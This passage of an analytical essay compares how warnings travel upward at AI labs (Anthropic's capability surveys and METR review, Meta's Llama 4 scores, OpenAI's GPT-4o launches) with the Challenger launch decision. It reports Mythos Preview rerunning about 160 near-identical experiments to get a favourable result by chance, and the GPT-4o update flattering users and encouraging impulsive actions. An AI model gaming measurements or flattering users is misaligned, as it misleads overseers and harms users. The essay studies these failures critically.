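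Anthropic evidently did not use its veto to suppress criticism here, but by Friedrich's rule a veto can have an effect without anyone using it. METR needed Anthropic's consent to publish this review and presumably hopes for access to future models, so it had a reason to choose mild words. The review shows little sign of that, since METR wrote plainly that the company's evidence did not support its conclusion. METR was also free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

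METR has since published at least one report that the participating companies had no right to approve, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR called this a meaningful improvement but conceded that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### The Mythos Preview survey

In April 2026 Anthropic described a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It surveyed 18 people this time. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could do so after three months of work on the scaffolding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company suspected these numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6, but that it had not held one.

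The change came about two weeks after METR sent its draft objections, which may have prompted it. Publishing the first answers is better than publishing only the corrected ones. But Anthropic still told readers to expect a correction in one direction, and it had again not asked whether anyone who answered "no" had misunderstood.

The employees' first answers barely differ between the two surveys, at five out of 16 (31%) and five out of 18 (28%). A reader who compares only the published results would see a sharp shift, from none out of 16 to five out of 18. Anthropic called the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview a striking leap, so a survey that measured capability well should probably have detected it. With so few respondents, chance could have hidden a real change. The employees may also have come to expect more of a replacement as they grew used to better tools.

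Anthropic no longer relied mainly on the survey, and the threshold was now the doubled pace of AI progress set out in its February policy. The company thought Mythos Preview had not reached this threshold mainly because staff had used the model widely in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer made that judgment based on his conversations with employees and his own observations. Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for the judgment.

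Influence is harder to detect in conversations with the officer than in the survey. Employees know that his opinion matters a great deal, and they may guess which answer would cause the company the least trouble. The survey had flaws, but METR could read its questions and count the answers, which it could not do with months of conversations.

Anthropic illustrated its reasoning with examples of Mythos Preview's failures. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most with identical code, to get a favourable measurement by chance. The examples show behaviour that few employers would accept from a researcher. But Anthropic found them by searching employees' complaints, so they don't measure how often the model performs as well as a person.

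Anthropic acknowledged much of this weakness itself. It described reports from its own users as "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable" and said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, which could have meant that AI was speeding up research, but the company attributed the gain to other causes. In the poll of 130 employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. This is consistent with the company's conclusion, because the threshold concerned the pace of progress, not individual output.

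### The Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The next Risk Report, in August, returned to the question of automated research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on it by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the report's new test, CoBench. Anthropic collected technical problems that its staff had already solved, left out those that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, and counted how many of the rest a model could trace to their cause.

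Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on this test and Model 2, an internal model, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff completely would score about 85%. Unlike survey answers, a model's score does not depend on what employees think their company expects. But people still chose the problems and set the 85% mark, and such a mark guards against wishful thinking only if they set it before they know the scores. The newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, lower than Mythos Preview, so the test is either noisy or measures only part of what makes a model useful in research.

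According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The company had also rewritten two of its thresholds. One had applied to models that could "significantly help" people develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, but now applied only to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic conceded that its models might give such people significant uplift, but judged that the models did not meet the new threshold.

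Because the question had changed, an assessor using the new wording could reach the convenient answer without distorting the findings. Anthropic's defence is that it had announced the problem in April, when it wrote that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help simply by making people more productive, and that it would probably revise the policy to match what it had meant. That is an honest reason to revise a badly worded rule, but a company would give the same reason if its model had crossed a line it had once taken seriously. Mowshowitz expects AI labs to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a real danger even if no threshold covers it. He would still prefer them to honour the original wording, since labs in a hurry to release a model can be expected to rationalize.

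Anthropic revised some of its risk findings upward. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also now says a risk it rated "very low" in February was already "low" then. Staff who always guessed at the most comfortable answer would be unlikely to have made these changes, though raising a rating is easier after an incident than before one.

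Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. METR did test a later pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic described the findings in their system card as consistent with its own assessment. That description is Anthropic's summary of METR's findings, whereas the review of the February report gave METR's own reasons for doubting the evidence.

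### Llama 4, where the hoped-for answer was high

Low scores suit a lab when it tests a model for danger, while high scores suit it when it tests the same model to advertise it. High scores suited Meta, the owner of Facebook, when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and published scores comparing them with its rivals' models.

One score came from LMArena, a website where visitors read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said the company should have been clearer about it.

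A rumour also circulated that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at the company, denied it and said early technical problems had caused the uneven quality users noticed.

Yann LeCun, who had recently left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different account to the Financial Times in January 2026. He said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests to get better scores. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

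Al-Dahle's denial and LeCun's account can both be true, because a company can publish a misleading table without training on test questions. Suppose one version of a model scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 60 in mathematics and 80 in conversation. If the company reports the better score for each test under a single name, both scores are genuine, but readers see a model that scores 80 on both tests when each version averages 70.

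Anthropic does much the same when it tests for dangerous abilities. For Opus 4.6, it used the highest score that any version had reached during training and called this the conservative approach. It was conservative in that case because the aim was to avoid missing a dangerous ability. The same method would flatter a model in an advertisement, so an investigator has to know what the people who chose the method hoped to find.

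LeCun's account leaves open who picked the versions, whether anyone told them to, and what their superiors knew. Zuckerberg's anger is consistent with a team guessing what he wanted and acting without telling him. It is equally consistent with him demanding high scores without asking how people got them, or being upset mainly because the model had disappointed and the public had noticed. Everybody at Meta surely knew that good scores were welcome, but that is true at any company launching a product, and it doesn't show whether the team's choice was anticipatory compliance or a response to an order.

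LeCun was also an imperfect witness. He had led Meta's research laboratory, not the group that built Llama 4, so he may have heard parts of the story second-hand. He had left to start his own company, and he had argued for years that language models like Llama would never reach human-level intelligence.

Outsiders noticed the difference between the two versions of Llama 4 within days, because anyone could download the model and try it. They had no comparable way to check what Anthropic's 16 employees really thought. Customers complain when a model is worse than advertised, but they have no reason to complain when a lab underrates a dangerous ability, so that error may go unnoticed until somebody uses the ability to do harm.

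## The Challenger launch decision

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, after a freezing night in Florida. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board, because hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold. A presidential commission led by William Rogers later questioned the people involved and collected their memos and charts. Outsiders can use that record to trace the engineers' warning upward to where it stopped, which they can't do for the assessments at Anthropic and Meta.

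### What each level certified

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how NASA approved a flight through the flight readiness review, which began with the contractors (Level IV) and ended at headquarters (Level I).

| Level | Official responsible for the boosters or the flight | What the level certified |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Joseph Kilminster, Morton Thiokol | In writing, that the boosters were ready to fly |
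| III | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall Space Flight Center | That he endorsed Thiokol's certificate |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, Johnson Space Center | That every part of the shuttle had passed assembly, tests and checks |
| I | Jesse Moore, NASA headquarters | That the shuttle was ready, apart from listed open items |

The Level I review took place about two weeks before launch. A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch, and senior officials encouraged everyone to report new problems to it.

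According to NASA's manual, the review should give officials enough information to judge a flight's readiness independently. The paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick, but it didn't mention any problem with the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA had classified the joint since December 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could kill the crew. The Commission still found that NASA had followed its process "in a procedural sense".

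### The teleconference of 27 January

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and each joint was sealed by two O-rings, one behind the other. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the first ring had to move into the widening gap within a fraction of a second. If it failed in the first 170 milliseconds, the second ring could take over. After 330 milliseconds the second ring had only a slight chance of sealing.

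Cold rubber is stiffer and springs back more slowly. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as the joint would. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

In the coldest launch before Challenger's, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), and soot blew past the first ring and blackened the grease behind it. When Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard on 27 January 1986 that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight, they asked for a meeting with NASA.

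The main teleconference began at about 8:45 that evening. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that a cold ring might move too slowly and fail when the second ring could no longer help. When asked to quantify this, he said he couldn't. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice.

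George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation, but added that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying, and he objected to setting a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. Witnesses at Kennedy Space Center remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Commission that he may have used some of those words, but that the quotation was out of context and he did not think anyone in Utah had heard it.

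Kilminster asked for five minutes in private, but Thiokol kept its line muted for about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. Mason then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and the four managers decided among themselves.

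At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund later tried to explain his change of mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, he said, but that evening its managers tried to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. He said it took him several days to notice the reversal.

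### What the top officials did not hear

Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all told the Commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Reinartz's deputy had suggested early in the evening that he alert Aldrich, and Reinartz acknowledged deciding against it. Moore says in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986) that he would have hoped the matter would reach Level II.

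Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich shortly before midnight. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings, which posed a risk to the crew. Mulloy explained that the sea conditions exceeded an advisory limit in the launch rules. The rules had no such limit for the temperature of the joint, so he considered the O-ring problem a Level III matter that his level had resolved.

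At about 5 a.m. the two men told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone had since agreed to launch. Lucas learned that the concern had included the 53°F limit, but he did not learn that most of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. He also saw Kilminster's signed recommendation.

Other information was lost much earlier. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis which concluded that low temperature had made leakage past the first ring more likely. The Rogers Commission found that one chart had replaced this analysis by the Level I review two weeks later, and that the chart did not mention temperature. The chart described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy".

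Someone may have been trying to save space, and the chart kept the main conclusion of the 18 pages, that the condition was acceptable. But it left out only the reason for doubt. Mulloy doesn't seem to have been hiding the problem, since he had ordered the full history himself and had taken the point about temperature to the next review.

In July 1985 Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle because an O-ring had failed to seal. Under the constraint, each flight needed a justification to go ahead. He then waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. NASA's rules required such constraints to be reported to Level II, but neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of this one.

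That December, Marshall's director of engineering wanted to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo supporting closure of the O-ring problem, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He was responding to a request rather than guessing at anyone's wishes. Mulloy said he had rejected the request to close the problem, but the tracking system's staff mistakenly marked it closed, so it did not come up as an open constraint in Challenger's review.

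### The flights without damage

During the teleconference, someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, so the damage did not seem to depend on the cold. Seven earlier flights had damage in the joints between segments, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Among these flights alone, the damage appears spread across the temperature range.

The Commission found that the managers had left the flights without damage out of this comparison. Its report plots the temperatures with and without those flights, though it doesn't say that anyone had such a chart that night. When the undamaged flights are included, damage is clearly more common at low temperatures. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

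These counts leave out the nozzle joints, which had a different design. They also mix flights from before and after early 1984, when NASA raised the leak-test pressure for the segment joints. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty that protected the rings, and all the cold flights came after the change. The Commission's flight-by-flight list can be used to check whether either point matters. The last column gives the chance that all the cold flights would be among the damaged ones if temperature made no difference.

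| Flights with damage | 63°F or below | 66°F or above | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment joints, all flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 0.3% |
| Segment joints, from February 1984 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1% |
| Segment or nozzle joints, all flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 20 | 9% |

One of the warm flights is counted as undamaged, but its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. The higher test pressure does not explain the pattern, but the pattern is much weaker when the nozzle joints are included, so an engineer who counted all the damage together could honestly have missed it. Even the first row covers only four cold flights, none of which launched at a temperature close to Challenger's 31°F.

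According to the Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol had carried out a careful analysis of this kind. Boisjoly and Thompson had every reason to present one, but they didn't have one either. Because nobody had put this evidence together, nobody softened it on its way up, and neither an anonymous channel nor a braver engineer would have brought it to Moore.

### Estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000

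In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

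The shuttle's 24 earlier flights were too few to show which estimate was right. Even at a risk of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, so a clean record was likely under either estimate. Feynman looked instead at near failures and at other rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. He thought special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

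Engineers disagreed among themselves. Those at Marshall put the risk of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, while those at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. Feynman collected many of his estimates after the accident, which may have made engineers more pessimistic, but hindsight can hardly explain the thousandfold gap between managers' and engineers' estimates. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in all and lost two, about 1 in 68.

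Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they and their engineers were hardly communicating. A NASA document he quotes suggests a third possibility, that managers inferred how safe the shuttle was from how safe it ought to be. It argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". If managers reasoned this way, the engineers' estimates played no part in the calculation, however frankly the engineers reported them.

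### The Commission's case: missing facts and a major customer

The Rogers Commission concluded that Moore and Aldrich very probably would not have launched if they had known all the facts. It criticized Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of passing them on. It also concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its advice "at the urging of Marshall" and against its engineers' views "to accommodate a major customer".

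The timing is the best evidence for the last charge. Thiokol made its first recommendation before hearing NASA's reaction. After hearing it, Thiokol's managers left the line and reversed the recommendation about half an hour later. Lund's first chart comes close to showing what Thiokol would have advised without knowing what NASA wanted.

Mason's technical reason for the change was that the managers had recalled a test in which a ring still sealed with 0.125 inches of it cut away. But that result was in the files by 1983, and it showed how much damage a ring could survive, not whether a cold ring would move in time. Mulloy had a more relevant argument. Two tests at 30°F suggested that a ring would respond quickly enough, though he conceded that they used a full-size ring and groove but not an actual joint.

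Nobody at NASA ordered Thiokol to change its advice, and Hardy had said he would accept the original advice. But Thiokol's managers almost certainly knew what their customer hoped to hear, and they had a commercial reason to agree. The reversal therefore looks like anticipatory compliance under heavy, open criticism. Mason denied that the criticism affected him much. Lund's account is more damaging, because he said Marshall's reaction had changed the question he was trying to answer.

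The Commission's claim that better-informed leaders would have stopped the launch is less well supported. Thomas and Lucas said they would have objected, but they said so after seven people had died. The Commission also found that an August 1985 briefing to headquarters on the O-rings was detailed enough to require action before the next flight. The briefing's conclusions included that it was safe to continue flying, and the flights continued.

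A warning about ice did reach Aldrich on the morning of the launch. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice on the launch tower might damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, testified that he told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. One of them told Aldrich at a meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe. Aldrich took this as a concern, not a request to stop. NASA's own engineers recommended going ahead, and he did.

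The ice did not cause the accident, and the Commission agreed with Aldrich that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous. But the episode shows that a top official could hear a contractor's doubts directly and still approve the launch. It also suggests that NASA managers at Aldrich's level, like those at Marshall, expected contractors to prove that a launch was unsafe.

### Vaughan's case: how damage became acceptable

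The sociologist Diane Vaughan also suspected misconduct at first. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind after reading the Commission's documents in the National Archives. She found that the Commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used, and that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for decisions.

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan argues against attributing such disasters to "amoral calculators", managers who break rules because they expect to gain more than they would lose if caught. She thinks people usually choose what seems reasonable to them, and that colleagues, routines and past decisions in their workplace shape what seems reasonable.

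*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) traces the normalization of deviance at NASA. In Vaughan's account, the agency repeated the same five steps: engineers noticed a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The next time, the agency judged new damage against what it had already accepted.

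The Commission's history of the O-rings fits this account well. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings at all.

| Launch | New damage | Why NASA kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | The first ring in one joint lost 0.053 inches | The next flight's review did not discuss it |
| February 1984 | First rings in two joints eroded | Thiokol expected at most 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed with 0.095 missing |
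| January 1985 | Soot passed a first ring, and heat reached the second | Limited exposure, and a second ring |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the second also eroded | Engineers blamed the leak test and raised its pressure |

Reviewers can come to accept much more damage without making any single decision that looks reckless. If they accept 20% more damage at each review than at the one before, after five reviews they will accept about two and a half times the original amount.

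Officials also spoke of a safety factor of three, because damage had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman thought this misused the term. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

The Commission's evidence about Marshall also supports Vaughan. Testimony and letters from the time show that Marshall's booster managers believed they had ample margin to fly with damaged O-rings. If so, when they told their superiors there was no serious problem, they were giving their own opinion and did not need to guess at anyone else's.

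Challenger is a difficult example of anticipatory compliance because engineers did object. In 1978 and 1979 engineers at Marshall called Thiokol's joint design unacceptable and warned of "catastrophic failure". In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report to his superior with "HELP!" He had come to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters, and told the Commission that he had said so, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

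These people had not accepted the damage as normal. NASA also did not follow all its rules, since Mulloy's launch constraint never reached Level II. If normalization were the whole explanation, Thiokol would have had no reason to recommend against the launch at first.

Yet even the engineers who objected to the launch had partly adapted to the joint's flaws. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly under normal conditions, and on 27 January he and his colleagues asked NASA only to stay within past experience. Their limit of 53°F was the temperature of the flight with the worst leakage past a segment joint. An engineer who held to the original design would have objected to launching at any temperature until the joint was fixed.

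Normalization best explains why NASA was still flying with this joint in January 1986, but it doesn't explain why Thiokol's managers gave up a limit that their engineers still believed in. The reaction of a powerful customer is a better explanation for that decision. Normalization also contributed to it, because years of accepted damage gave Mulloy respectable arguments and meant the engineers had to show why this flight was different.

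### What each reading implies for prevention

If the Commission is right about the missing facts, NASA needed to make it harder to keep bad news from top officials. It could have required every launch constraint and waiver to be reported to all levels of management, and let engineers who disagreed with their managers speak directly to the person deciding whether to launch. To guard against its own pressure on the contractor as a customer, NASA could have recorded the contractor's advice before anyone at the agency commented on it. If the contractor later reversed that advice, it would have had to give a written reason, which top officials could compare with the original.

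If Vaughan is right, punishment is less promising, as it is with auditors who sincerely think the accounts are sound. Her 1998 article cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed signs that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. She wants regulators to pay more attention to the setting in which people decide. For the O-rings, this could have meant asking people who had not approved the earlier flights to compare each new finding with the original design requirement instead of with the last flight.

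Neither remedy would have been enough by itself. Sending more reports to headquarters does little good if the people there have also grown used to the damage, as the August 1985 briefing suggests they had. A fresh reviewer with strict standards can't apply them to a constraint that a project manager hasn't reported to his superiors.

AI labs face the same choice about what to compare a new model with. Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model is only as reassuring as its assessment of that earlier model. A company that keeps accepting models slightly more capable than the last one also has to check the total increase in capability against the danger it originally set out to avoid.

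NASA redesigned the booster joint after 1986, and it did not fail again. The organizational corrections did not last as well. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The accident board found that foam had come off on many earlier flights and that managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. NASA had completed 87 flights between the two accidents, and each safe landing had made the foam look less dangerous. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Vaughan considers the decision process similar to the one behind Challenger.

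## Launch decisions at AI labs: GPT-4o and later models

When a launch goes wrong, an investigator has to work out whether people withheld a warning, softened it on its way up, or delivered it and were overruled. Only the first two are upward distortion. Before the Challenger launch, NASA's Arnold Aldrich never heard the concerns about the O-rings, but he did hear a contractor's doubts about ice and launched anyway. Better reporting could have informed him of the O-ring concerns, but he already knew about the doubts over ice.

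The remedies differ too. If testers keep quiet or word their warnings too mildly, a company can protect them, question them directly or compare their summaries with their notes. None of that helps if a director reads the full warning and launches anyway. The company would then have to limit what she can decide alone.

AI labs publish little about how they decide to launch a model. Much of the best evidence comes from two OpenAI releases that employees later described to reporters: GPT-4o in May 2024 and an update to it in April 2025.

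### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks. According to a 2024 Washington Post report, republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party, which one of the Post's three anonymous sources said was planned "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch." The testers fitted the tests into a single week, although employees complained.

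OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognized the launch had been stressful. It said it had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said a week had been enough to complete them. But he conceded the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team had told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

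He also said the team prepared carefully, holding dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he discussed the tight schedule with company leaders, including chief technology officer Mira Murati. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

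The concern about time therefore reached the top leaders, who kept the date but accepted a fallback. Nobody in the Post's account claims that testers hid or played down a danger they had found, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass.

The fallback plan also made bad news less disruptive. If a tester had found something alarming, OpenAI could have launched a different version instead of canceling the launch. But the plan did not give testers more time to find problems.

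A hurried test can miss a danger even if everyone reports honestly. If a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, testers with time for 300 attempts have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). With time for only 60, they have a 45% chance, and if they see nothing, they will report that they found nothing. OpenAI's testers completed the tests they had planned. However, a team that knows it will have one week may plan only a week's worth of tests, and no one would then record the tests it left out.

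The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The less time the group's members have, the more they must rely on the scorecard of risks they receive, and the less likely they are to notice a missing caveat.

The party is weaker evidence than it sounds because, although staff could infer from it which result their leaders expected, they expected the same result themselves. Testimony from former employees is also hard to apply to this launch. Jan Leike, who resigned days after it, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but he had led a different safety team. William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had resigned in February, before the launch.

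According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

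OpenAI explained the failure a week after the launch, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing their reactions. The winner was a version staff called HH.

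| Check | Result for HH | Could it reveal flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good | Poorly, because none specifically measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Among the best candidates | Hardly, because they mostly covered misuse by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily | No, because people often like flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt it was slightly off | Yes, if they recognized the problem and said so |

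In its review, OpenAI described the launch decision as a choice between good results on its tests and the "subjective flags" of a few experts. It launched the model because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the experts.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, even though it measured the reactions of real users. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and a model that had learned to flatter would do well on a test that also measured approval.

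Suppose one update in five has a serious behaviour problem, such as flattering users. These updates pass the A/B test 95% of the time, and sound ones pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the chance of a problem from 20% to 21%, so it shouldn't reassure anyone. Suppose also that experts feel something is off in 60% of bad updates and 20% of sound ones. Their unease alone raises the chance of a problem to 43%, and combined with a pass it raises it to 44%. With these invented figures, nearly all of the useful information comes from the experts' unease, even though they can't say exactly what is wrong.

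### What the decision-makers heard

OpenAI wrote that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member told them that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

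In both accounts, testers had doubts and OpenAI launched anyway, so this was at least partly a case of decision-makers hearing a warning and overruling it. But it is unclear how much of the warning reached them. The team may have discussed sycophancy in its own channel and told the decision-makers only that the model felt off, in which case it softened the warning. Or the decision-makers may have read the whole objection, and OpenAI may have described it more mildly to the public afterwards. With hindsight, the employees may also remember the warning as clearer than it was, as may have happened at Nokia.

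The messages in the channel and the notes from the launch meeting could settle this, but neither account reproduces them. The question matters because a mild warning is much easier to overrule. A leader who overruled a complaint that the model felt slightly off, taking it as a matter of taste, might have heeded a warning that it encouraged users' delusions.

It is also unclear how high in the company the warning went. OpenAI's review doesn't name the people who made the launch decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for his team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality", but his announcement doesn't show whether anyone had told him about the testers' doubts.

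Altman had received an earlier sign of trouble directly from users, without any employee having to speak up. In March, he and other leaders got emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked some of his lieutenants to look into it. But the emails did not concern HH, and OpenAI could not see how common the problem was because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

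OpenAI had also debated the general danger years before. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, found that its technology sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers to questions about suicide and eating disorders. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A warning like this may do little to stop a launch five years later unless someone has turned it into a test that new models must pass. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, while OpenAI had research under way but no such test in its launch process.

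OpenAI more clearly accepted a known problem after it withdrew HH and restored GG, the March version. Altman, the chief executive, then publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic, so the problem had not been kept from him. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

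### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to consider blocking a launch over a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try certain models early.

These changes mainly address the overruling of warnings. A tester's doubt can now stop a launch even if it has not been quantified. But this also makes doubts harder to voice. An employee may readily mention that a model feels odd when the remark is one comment among many, but hesitate when it could delay a release that hundreds of colleagues have worked on. OpenAI would then receive fewer vague warnings, even though it has decided to take them more seriously.

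The commercial pressure also remained. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Testers who read the memo knew what the company hoped a new model would do. They also knew from HH that ignoring testers could embarrass the company, so it is hard to say how the two together affected what they reported.

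### The model that OpenAI shelved

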